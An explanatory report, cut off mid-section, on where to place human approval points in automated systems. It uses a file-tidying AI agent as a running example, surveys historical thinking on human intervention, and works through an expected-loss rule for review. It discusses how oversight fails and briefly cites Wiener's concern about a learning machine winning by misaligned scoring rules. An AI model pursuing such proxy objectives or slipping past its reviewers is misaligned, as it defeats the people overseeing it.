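# Where to place human decisions in automated systems

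## What a human decision point is and where one can go

A human decision point is a place in an automated process where a person's choice can change what happens next. For example, a pilot can switch off the autopilot, and a bank clerk may have to release a large payment before the bank's software sends it. This report calls the person who decides a "reviewer", whether their title is operator, approver or supervisor. Placement matters because a reviewer can prevent only what has not happened yet, and because people have limited attention. A decision made after the money has left the account changes little, and stopping for a decision at every step may take more time than the automation saves.

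### Six places to decide in one process

Suppose a company tells a software agent to tidy its shared drive. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. The AI company Anthropic offers one called Cowork, and shows it sorting a desktop of more than 180 items into five folders and removing three empty junk files. Tidying a company drive is the same job with more at stake, because the drive holds other people's contracts and payroll records.

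The office manager first decides the goal. "Tidy the drive" leaves nearly every choice to the agent, so the manager can specify whether to sort by date or by project, and what to keep, archive or delete. The manager also decides at this stage which folders the agent can open. Blocking access to payroll, for example, removes the need to review what the agent does with payroll files.

The agent then scans the drive and proposes a plan with a folder structure and a list of files to archive and files to delete. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than simply accepting or rejecting it. For example, a manager who sees that the agent would delete everything untouched for a year can save the tax records by changing the limit to ten years.

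The manager can also write standing rules, which are decisions made in advance about a whole class of later actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a rule can allow a tool without approval, ask for confirmation each time, or deny the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. On the shared drive, the manager could allow moves, require confirmation for deletions, and deny any change in the legal folder. If the agent then tried to delete an old contract from that folder, the ask and deny rules would both match, but the deny rule would apply and no reviewer would see a request. The software around the model enforces these rules, whereas a line in the agent's instructions such as "leave the legal folder alone" influences only what the agent tries to do.

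Under an ask rule, the reviewer gets an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. In Anthropic's Cowork, for example, the user has to select "Allow" before the agent can permanently delete anything. Some approvals cover more than they appear to. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command, so approving it sets a standing rule.

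Prompts don't have to come at fixed steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on their own under normal conditions and stop for a person when a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Handing a case to a reviewer in this way is called escalation.

While the agent works, the manager can watch its progress and stop it. Stopping usually requires another decision. If the manager stops the agent after 400 of 1,000 moves, the drive is partly in the old order and partly in the new, and somebody has to decide whether to finish the moves or undo them.

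Last, the manager can read a summary of the changes and put files back where necessary. This inspection is a decision point only while something can still change. If the agent has emptied the trash and no backup exists, the manager can learn what was deleted but can't restore it. The manager can also miss an error, because a neat set of folders looks the same whether or not a contract went missing on the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and they want people to supervise the agent while it runs.

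### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's position in a running process relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the result. A person is in the loop when the process waits for their decision before acting, as when the agent finds a duplicate and leaves it alone until the manager answers. A person is on the loop when the process acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody is deciding or watching at the time the process acts, as when the agent sorts the drive at three in the morning.

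A person who is out of the loop can still influence the system. The manager set the goal and wrote the rules the evening before, and will read the summary at nine. There are also mixed designs, such as a counterfactual loop, in which the system acts on a prediction of what a person would say and consults a real person only on a small random sample. It might ask the manager about one deletion in fifty and decide the rest using a model of the manager's past answers.

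A single run can pass through all of these positions. For example, nobody may watch the moves it makes overnight, while a batch of deletions waits until morning for approval. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement: the person approves every action; approves significant steps and can take over at any time; approves only critical steps and failures; or only observes. IMDA describes the last as a process that needs no approval and that somebody may audit afterwards, so it covers both a manager watching the screen (on the loop) and one who opens the log the following week (out of the loop).

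A separate choice is whether an action proceeds when nobody responds. Suppose that at nine o'clock the agent posts a list of 300 files it has classed as duplicates. Under consent, it deletes them only if a person approves, so the files stay if the manager is ill. Under veto, it deletes them at five unless a person objects before then, even if the manager is ill and can't respond.

A system's default action is what it does when no human answers in time. With a veto, the default is that the proposed action goes ahead. Consent allows several defaults, such as waiting indefinitely, skipping the file and carrying on sorting, or sending the request to somebody else. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when reviewers can't be reached, and also when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy.

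Whether a person can act in time depends on the time budget, which runs from when someone could first notice a problem until nobody can prevent or undo it. If the list appears at nine and the agent permanently deletes the files at five, the time budget is eight hours. If the files sit in a trash folder for thirty days after that, it is thirty days and eight hours. A manager who first opens the message at four has already lost seven of those hours.

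### Ten levels of automation

The oldest scheme still in wide use for describing how people and machines divide work is a scale of ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave in 2000, using the file agent as an example.

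| Level | Division of work | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | An employee sorts everything by hand |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | It lists every folder where a file could go |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | It lists three likely folders |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | It names one folder, and the employee moves the file |
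| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It moves the file after a click |
| 6 | The computer allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It moves the file at five unless the employee objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | It moves the file and sends a report |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | It keeps a log for anyone who asks |
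| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the moves that its program rates as important |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It sorts the drive and takes no instructions |

At level 5 (consent), the computer doesn't act if the person stays silent, but at level 6 (veto), it does. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much of the choosing the computer has done before the person looks, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale puts all these levels in one order, but the step from 8 to 9 has little in common with the step from 4 to 5.

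The scale also starts late in the process. It covers who picks an option and who carries it out, but almost nothing about how the computer found the files or classified one as a duplicate.

### Four functions, and why one label says little

In their 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. Each function can have its own degree of automation, from low to high.

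| Function | Agent searches, employee deletes | Employee searches, agent deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent scans the whole drive | The employee looks through the folders |
| Analysing it | The agent marks files as duplicate or out of date | The employee works out which files are out of date |
| Choosing | The employee picks files from the agent's list | The employee picks files |
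| Acting | The employee deletes them by hand | The agent deletes the whole batch without asking again |

Both designs have a human in the loop, but they go wrong in different places. When the agent does the searching, the employee cannot make decisions about files the scan missed, and sees the files the scan found already labeled "duplicate". When the agent does the deleting, the employee knows the files well, but the agent can remove hundreds of them by misreading one folder name.

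Two real systems show the same division, with analysis largely automated and the choice formally left to people. At the Bank of Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, agents extract figures from a customer's tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. Staff check the figures and make the decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, while officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation.

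*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that uses the Durham program as an example, points out that a recommendation already rests on a chain of automatic steps, starting with which data count as relevant. If the person accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the whole process is in effect automated, even though that person formally makes the decision. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

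The label "human in the loop" is also vague because of its history, so two people can agree to have a human in the loop but want that person to do different things. Mitchell and colleagues trace the term to separate fields with different purposes. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses can serve as training data.

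*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) objects to any single ladder of autonomy because it mixes up how capable the model is with what it has permission to do, how long it keeps going, and how directly its actions reach the world. The objection seems right for the shared drive, where a weak model with permission to delete can do more damage than a strong one that may only recommend. "Human in the loop" is less useful than a fuller description: the agent finds and rates files by itself, deletes only with consent, and skips a file if nobody answers within a day. From that description, a reader can work out what will happen to a contract.

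### Reviewer errors and reversibility

A reviewer can approve a bad action, such as deleting a "duplicate" that was the only signed copy of a contract, or block a good one, such as archiving a folder that nobody has needed for years. Either error is easy to avoid if the reviewer accepts more of the other. A manager who refuses every deletion never loses a contract but never gets a tidy drive, so the number of lost contracts alone is a poor measure of the manager's judgement. Blocked good actions are also harder to notice, because people complain when a contract goes missing but not when clutter stays where it was.

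Two tendencies make reviewers more likely to approve bad actions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Habituation is the decline in attention when the same kind of request comes many times, so a reviewer gives the two-hundredth deletion prompt less thought than the second.

The harm from a wrong approval depends largely on reversibility, meaning whether somebody can restore the earlier state, with how much effort or expense, and for how long. Moving a file is easy to reverse if the agent keeps a record of the old location. Permanent deletion without a backup is irreversible. IMDA contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can reschedule after an error, with sending emails to outside parties, which it treats as irreversible, along with payments. Contracts and sales are also hard to reverse because they create obligations to other people.

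Undoing a command does not always undo its effects. If the agent makes a folder public by mistake, the manager can withdraw the link in seconds, but a competitor may already have read the price list inside.

Reversibility is partly a design choice. If an agent archives every file before deleting it and keeps the copy for ninety days, the deletion can be reversed during that time, and a reviewer can catch mistakes that a hurried approver missed. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, lets the agent in its own IT support handle password resets without an engineer in the loop because staff can correct mistakes later. A reviewer also regularly audits a selection of the cases. Dayos does not let the agent change security settings or live software, where mistakes are severe and hard to undo.

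## What early designers argued about human intervention

The English mathematician Charles Babbage worked out how a machine could stop for human help long before anyone had built a computer. His Analytical Engine, which he never finished, was a general-purpose mechanical calculator that took its instructions from punched cards. In his memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he explains what happens when a calculation needs a logarithm. The engine rings a bell and stops. An attendant reads off the number, say 2303, finds the card for its logarithm in a drawer and puts it in the machine. The engine checks the card and continues the calculation if it is right. If it is wrong, the engine rings a louder bell, stops again and displays the words "Wrong tabular number".

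The attendant is in the loop, since the engine can't continue until the card arrives, but has very little to decide because only one card is correct. This also lets the engine check the attendant's work. If each card carries the number as well as its logarithm, a simple comparison catches a card from the wrong place in the drawer. Babbage had raised a question that designers still dispute: how far should a machine check the people who are supposed to be checking it? He suspected that the attendant might be unnecessary, because the engine could probably calculate a logarithm faster than anyone could fetch one. He didn't consider requests that have no known right answer, such as a request to delete a contract, where the machine has no similar test for whether a manager was right to approve it.

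### Turing's choice machines

In a 1936 paper reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Alan Turing defined a kind of machine that depends on a person's choices. His machines are abstract devices that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading make up its "configuration". The configuration completely determines an automatic machine's next move, but it sometimes leaves a choice machine with several possible moves. The choice machine then cannot continue until "an external operator" picks one. Turing's example was work with axiomatic systems, where a proof can often continue in more than one way.

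He then set choice machines aside, and a footnote later in the paper shows how to do without the operator. Suppose every choice is between two options, written 0 and 1. A proof that involves *n* choices, *i*₁ to *i*ₙ, corresponds to the single number

2ⁿ + *i*₁2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + *i*ₙ

The choices 1, 0, 1, for example, give 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. An automatic machine can work through proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and will eventually reach any proof an operator could have found. This search may take a long time, because twenty choices allow about a million sequences.

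Replacing the operator with a search works here because a wrong choice in a proof wastes only time, and the machine can abandon that line and try another. An agent can't try both answers to "delete this file?" unless it has a copy to restore. Turing was writing about logic and had no reason to consider choices with effects outside the machine, but such choices are central to current arguments about replacing a reviewer with search or prediction.

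### Taking the operator out from between the steps

By the end of 1945, Turing had a practical reason to remove the operator. He had joined Britain's National Physical Laboratory to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, describe his proposal as 48 typed pages covering everything from general principles to circuit diagrams and sample programs. With earlier calculating machines, people had to take intermediate results out and put them back at the right moment, and Turing wanted the ACE to do this itself. He listed three advantages. The machine would be free of the "human brake", his term for the operator's effect on its speed. Human mistakes would disappear, although mechanical ones might partly replace them. The machine could also carry out longer and more complicated processes than people could easily manage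 by hand.

Turing made the same case in person to the laboratory's executive committee in March 1946. According to the minutes, reproduced in Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, he said that fast arithmetic was not enough, and that high overall speed required every operation to be automatic, including moving numbers from place to place. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, estimated that the electronics would work about a hundred thousand times as fast as a person. At that ratio, a step that takes a person ten seconds takes the machine a ten-thousandth of a second, so a thousand steps take a tenth of a second. Adding one ten-second human step lengthens the run to 10.1 seconds, and the human step accounts for 99 per cent of that time.

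Turing told the committee that people should make the decisions when they wrote the machine's instructions. Darwin asked what would happen if the machine had to add up a series that everyone wrongly believed to converge, meaning that its running total would approach a fixed value. Turing replied that the "controller", the person who wrote the instructions, had to say in advance what the machine should do. The controller could specify a fixed number of terms, or tell the machine to stop once the latest term fell below some small amount. Preferably, the controller would study the mathematics first and build in a suitable test. When Darwin asked about equations with several solutions, Turing gave much the same answer and admitted that writing the instructions might be "finicky".

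These are standing rules, and one of Turing's own examples shows how they can fail. A machine adding the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, with a rule to stop when a term is smaller than 0.001, stops after about a thousand terms. Its total, near 7.49, looks like an answer, but the true sum grows without limit. A person watching the total creep upwards might have become suspicious, but nobody would have been watching at electronic speed. Turing planned an elaborate system of checks that would immediately indicate the failure of any part of the machine. He conceded that the checking system could itself fail, but said that the probability of an undetected error could be made very small. However, a check on the valves and circuits doesn't reveal that the controller chose a bad stopping rule.

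The later dispute is over whether to settle doubtful cases in advance or have a reviewer present when they arise. Turing's approach suits work where someone can list those cases beforehand. He seems to have underestimated how often a capable controller would miss one.

Turing was optimistic about the work that would remain for people. In his 1945 proposal for the ACE computer, he wrote that writing instructions should be "very fascinating" because anyone could turn the purely mechanical parts over to the machine. In 1947 he expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, the clerks who then did calculations by hand. In a passage that Carpenter and Doran quote, he also predicted that programmers might resist the automation of their own jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

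### Fitts and Licklider on sharing the work

Turing gave the machine every task it could do, but the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed first comparing people with machines, then giving each task to whichever does it better. What engineers now call the Fitts list appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report he edited on how to design air traffic control around its operators. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing,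 and doing many things at once.

The Fitts list is easy to use, which probably explains why it has lasted, but its entries are now dated, most obviously the one on pattern recognition. Fitts and his colleagues knew that machines would improve, but a designer who assigns a decision to people only because they are better at it has to reconsider whenever machines catch up. A person may also need to keep a decision for reasons other than skill, such as being answerable for the result. The engineer Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that the comparison itself was a mistake. He argued that if a designer can describe a task precisely enough to compare a person with a machine at it, somebody can usually build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to favour the machine. He preferred to treat people and machines as complementary.

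The same 1951 report warns that people are poor monitors and that designers should be very cautious about assuming a person can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. Users of the list often omit this warning, yet dividing work task by task tends to create exactly that job, because it assigns the routine work to the machine and leaves the person to handle whatever happens when the routine fails.

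In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers should make decisions together, without dividing the work into separate parts or depending rigidly on a program written in advance. Licklider, who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, supported this with a record he kept of his own technical work in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours on calculations to make some data comparable, and then a few seconds comparing them.

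Licklider concluded that the computer should do the preparation while the person set the goals, suggested hypotheses and judged the results. They would have to take turns quickly, but computer users at that time handed in a complete program and collected the results later. Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle that way. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, receives a twenty-foot sheet of paper that only suggests something else to try.

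In Licklider's proposal the person's input makes the process faster, whereas in Turing's it slows the process down. Turing's position fits the work he had in mind, calculations whose method somebody had already chosen, while Licklider's fits problems that people understand only after seeing some intermediate results. People face much the same choice today when they decide whether an agent should finish a task alone or come back with questions. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, since machines might eventually do most of the thinking on their own. He said much less about how a person working with a machine whose suggestions are usually good would notice the occasional wrong one.

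### Wiener's argument about time, and Samuel's reply

Two months after Licklider's paper appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a much more pessimistic view of the same difference in speed. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common assumption that because people build a machine, they can interfere with it at any time and change what it does.

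Wiener began with machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it, using tactics its programmer hadn't foreseen. Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand everything such a machine did, but he objected that the machine may finish its task long before they do, which makes their criticism too late to matter. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. If people act too slowly, they can lose effective control of a machine even though they are formally in charge of it. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but has already hit it.

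A faster switch would not solve the problem, because a person also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, when we are in charge of a fast machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Two of his other examples illustrate different problems that are easy to confuse. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water. He can see that the room is flooding, but he doesn't know the command to stop the broom, and he might drown before finding it in his master's library. In the second example, a factory owner sets a bottle plant to maximum production and goes bankrupt. The owner could have stopped the plant on any day, but the information about unsold bottles arrived six months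 too late. A stop button would help neither of them. The boy needs to know the command beforehand, and the owner needs earlier sales figures.

Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was especially worried about a learning machine that controlled weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win under those rules even if the country did not survive.

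This advice moves the human decision to the beginning, when people know least about what will happen, and Wiener himself thought that they often state their purposes badly. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves, arguing that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener anticipated present disputes about whether anyone can meaningfully supervise a system that acts faster than a person can follow, and engineers have since turned his central point into calculations of the time budget. He missed that designers could slow the machine down at selected points. He treated the difference in speed as fixed, but an agent can be made to wait overnight before it empties the trash, which removes its speed advantage where acting quickly is dangerous.

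Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program. Wiener later cited it in *God and Golem, Inc* as a machine that "learns, or at least appears to learn". Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better than the program's author in eight or ten hours of machine time, so he and Wiener largely agreed about what the program did, but they disagreed about its implications.

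Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to the title of Wiener's article. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he argued, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had set out to reject almost exactly this view. Samuel held that any intentions a machine appears to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He allowed that future programs might change those rules, or change how they changed them, and that one machine might design another, but he maintained that no machine could do any of this until someone had told it how.

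Samuel had a point about responsibility. When an automated process causes harm, "the machine did it" is a poor excuse for whoever set it running, and lawyers and engineers still argue about how far back to trace the decision. But his reply to Wiener is weak, because Wiener's argument about time does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has none and does exactly what its owner told it to do. A program may follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them, too quickly for anyone to correct it. Samuel did not foresee how little his principle would help a supervisor once developers began to train systems on examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Those developers have still "put in" everything that comes out, but they can't read the trained system and predict what it will do.

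### Programmers online and offline

None of these writers had tested their views on where to put the human input. Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant of the System Development Corporation, a Californian software company, ran one of the first controlled experiments. Their 1968 paper, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, dealt with a practical question about time-sharing, which had recently allowed many people to use one computer at once, each at their own terminal, much as Licklider had wanted. Critics thought time-sharing wasteful and suspected that programmers with immediate access would think less carefully.

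In the first experiment, twelve experienced programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations typed in by a user and one to find the way through a maze. Each programmer did one problem online, running and correcting the program at a terminal, and the other offline, handing in a run and waiting for the results. The order and pairing varied, so some programmers did each problem online and others did it offline.

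| Problem | Debugging time, online | Debugging time, offline | Computer time, online | Computer time, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34.5 hours | 50.2 hours | 1,266 seconds | 907 seconds |
| Maze | 4.0 hours | 12.3 hours | 229 seconds | 191 seconds |

On average, the online programmers spent about a third less of their own time on the algebra problem and two thirds less on the maze, but used 40 and 20 per cent more computer time, respectively. Debugging was also faster online in a second experiment, with nine trainees. Whether the trade was worthwhile depended on how much programmers' time and computer time cost, and it became steadily more attractive as computers got cheaper.

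Performance varied more between individuals than between conditions. On the algebra problem, the fastest programmer finished debugging in 6 hours and the slowest in 170. That range pools online and offline work, so it exaggerates how much people differ under equal conditions. But with about six people in each group, one very slow programmer could still shift an average considerably, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

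The experiment supports Licklider for work in which a person learns something from each result. It is weaker evidence about approving or refusing actions, because a faulty run did no damage and the programmer could try again. Sackman and colleagues measured how quickly people reached a working program, and their design could not measure how many harmful actions a hurried person would let through. They also studied people who were busy the whole time, and did not foresee that the more common job would be monitoring a process that nearly always works.

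### Bainbridge on the work that is left over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, examines the work that automation leaves to people. Designers, she wrote, often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove as much of the human role as possible. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and designers still leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Turing had expected the leftover work to be the interesting part, whereas Bainbridge described an arbitrary collection of tasks, assigned with little thought about whether a person could do them well.

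An operator's main duties in an automated plant are to monitor the process and to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over manual control requires skill, which declines without practice. A skilled operator makes a few small adjustments, while one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. An operator called over in an emergency has no time to do this. The process is also behaving unusually in an emergency, so the operators with the least practice must take over when the task is hardest.

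Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited wartime research on vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Later work on attention has refined this finding. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller reaches its limit. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than the operator can, the operator has no good way to check those decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

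Her suggestions included giving operators a period of manual control in each shift, training them on simulators, and making automatic systems fail obviously. She did not conclude that designers should automate less. She admitted that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. She also saw that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would not have.

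Most of Bainbridge's argument has held up well, and she anticipated the current dispute over whether a reviewer who almost never intervenes is a real safeguard or someone to blame afterwards. Her account of why people keep certain tasks fits some modern systems less well. Her operators did the work that machines could not do, and their problems got harder as the automation improved. A manager who approves an agent's deletions may hold that job even though the agent could decide well alone, because the company wants a person to make the final decision. That manager may review hundreds of easy cases with a serious mistake somewhere among them.

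## Deciding which decisions need a person

A company that pays a manager to approve an agent's actions should know what it gets for the money. General arguments for and against requiring approval seldom settle a particular case, because the answer depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the manager would notice.

### Arguments for and against asking

Suppose a company's agent is told to pay any invoice that matches an order, and it receives a matching invoice for a machine that arrived broken. A clerk who knew about the damage would hold the payment, even though the instructions don't mention broken machines. Cases like this are the main argument for a human decision, because nobody can write down in advance everything they want. Turing would have answered that the company should write a better rule, and he was right about problems that recur. A stronger objection is that the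 clerk may not know what the company wants either. A clerk who sees only the invoice and the order, and isn't told that the machine arrived broken, will approve the payment as the agent would.

People may also handle unfamiliar cases better, since they can draw on knowledge from outside the job. But an unfamiliar case reaches a person only if something flags it, and software that misreads a strange invoice may rate it as ordinary. Simple rules help because they work even when that rating is wrong. For example, the company can require a person to approve the first payment to any new supplier.

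Legitimacy is a reason to involve a person even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. If the police hold a suspect because of a risk score, the suspect can reasonably expect someone to have listened to their side. But an officer who signs whatever is on the screen hasn't listened, a problem the EDPS paper calls quasi-automation. An appeal to someone with time to listen may serve the suspect better than a hurried signature at the start.

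People also want someone to be answerable when things go wrong. The company can do this by making a director answerable for every payment the agent makes, without requiring a clerk to approve each invoice. Holding the clerk answerable is unfair if the clerk gets only ten seconds per invoice, and it mostly protects whoever designed the job.

Human decisions, however, are slow and expensive. A bank that waits for an analyst before freezing a stolen card gives the thief more time to spend. But an invoice due in thirty days can usually wait until the afternoon, and a company can limit the cost by having people review only a few actions. People are also inconsistent, and two clerks may treat the same invoice differently. But a faulty program repeats its mistake in every similar case. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, because two people who make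 different mistakes can catch each other's.

The most serious objection to human review is that it can give false reassurance. Developers may test less and managers may worry less once there is a reviewer, even if the reviewer catches almost nothing. The best reply is that a company can measure what its reviewers catch, and improve or remove a review that fails.

### An expected-loss rule for one action

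To decide whether the agent should ask about a particular invoice, the company can compare expected losses. It calculates an expected loss by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong payment goes through. If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the reviewer catches a wrong payment with probability *d* and blocks a good one with probability *f*. Blocking a good payment costs *B*, perhaps a late fee and an annoyed supplier. Asking costs *c* every time, which covers the reviewer's pay and the harm from delay. With a reviewer, the expected loss is

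*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

Asking is worthwhile when this is less than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides gives the rule to ask a person when

*p·d·L* > (1 − *p*)·*f·B* + *c*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs, including good payments blocked by mistake.

Suppose that one payment in a hundred is wrong (*p* = 0.01), a wrong payment loses £10,000, the reviewer blocks 3 per cent of good payments at £100 each, and asking costs £20. The right side is 0.99 × 0.03 × 100 + 20, or about £23. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong payments, the left side is £90 and the agent should ask. If the reviewer catches only 15 per cent, the left side is £15 and asking does net harm. The break-even detection rate is 22.97 ÷ 100, or about 23 per cent.

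| Case | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 90% | £90 | £23 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 15% | £15 | £23 | No |
| Reviewer catches 15%, but asking costs only £2 | £15 | £5 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 90%, but the company can undo the error for £500 | £4.50 | £23 | No |

Over 10,000 invoices, the reviewer who catches 15 per cent of wrong payments stops 15 out of 100 and saves the company £150,000. But the reviews cost £200,000, and blocking 297 good payments costs another £29,700, so the company ends up about £80,000 worse off. Someone who looked only at the 15 wrong payments stopped would think the review was working.

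The table's third row shows that a poor check is still worthwhile if it is cheap enough. Most of the £23 pays for the reviewer's time, so a screen that brings the evidence together can lower that cost even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. The last row supports letting agents act alone where staff can correct mistakes later.

False reassurance also affects the calculation, because having a reviewer can change *p*. At *p* = 0.01, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of wrong payments prevents an expected loss of £30, and the review costs £23. If developers become less careful because of the reviewer and the error rate rises to 1.2 per cent, the expected loss with a reviewer is 0.012 × 0.7 × 10,000, or £84, compared with £100 with no reviewer and the original error rate. The review then saves £16, which is less than it costs.

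The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing £100 million. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should give it more weight than its cash value. A few thousand past invoices are also too few to estimate a one-in-a-million chance. Legitimacy is hard to include in the calculation too. It seems better to settle separately which decisions people are owed a human judgement on, and use the calculation for the rest.

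In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a similar calculation from the worker's side. Their formula for the value of checking multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and by what the worker gains from correcting it, then subtracts the effort of checking. The gain is reduced by the work of redoing the task and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. But workers decide how hard to check based on their own gains and losses, which may be much smaller than the employer's.

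If a missed fraud costs the clerk the equivalent of £500 in embarrassment and lost bonus, a thorough check that catches 90 per cent of frauds is worth £4.50 to the clerk. A clerk who would rather lose £4.50 than make the effort will approve without reading, even if they are not lazy and do not trust the machine too much. In Huang and colleagues' model, the best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in checking ability can move a worker from doing the whole job by hand to handing it all to the AI and checking the result.

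If reviewers don't have time for every action that passes the test, *c* should include the value of the other reviews they give up. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget of human answers among tasks where AI predictions need correcting. If the company knows each task's difficulty, the best number of human answers is proportional to √(*wA/c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *A* is its difficulty, measured as the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and *c* is the cost of an answer. A task with four times the unexplained variation therefore gets twice as many answers. Their method, which learns the difficulties as it goes, matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers in simulations, but only up to 4.5 per cent fewer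 in a real survey. The gain is largest when tasks differ widely. The formula itself doesn't carry over to approvals, because it was designed for estimating averages, not stopping bad actions.

### From Chow's reject rule to learned deferral

The engineer C. K. Chow worked on the same problem for machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he showed when a machine should reject a character instead of naming it, and leave it for other handling, such as inspection by a person. If a correct reading carries no penalty, the machine should reject a character when the chance of error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

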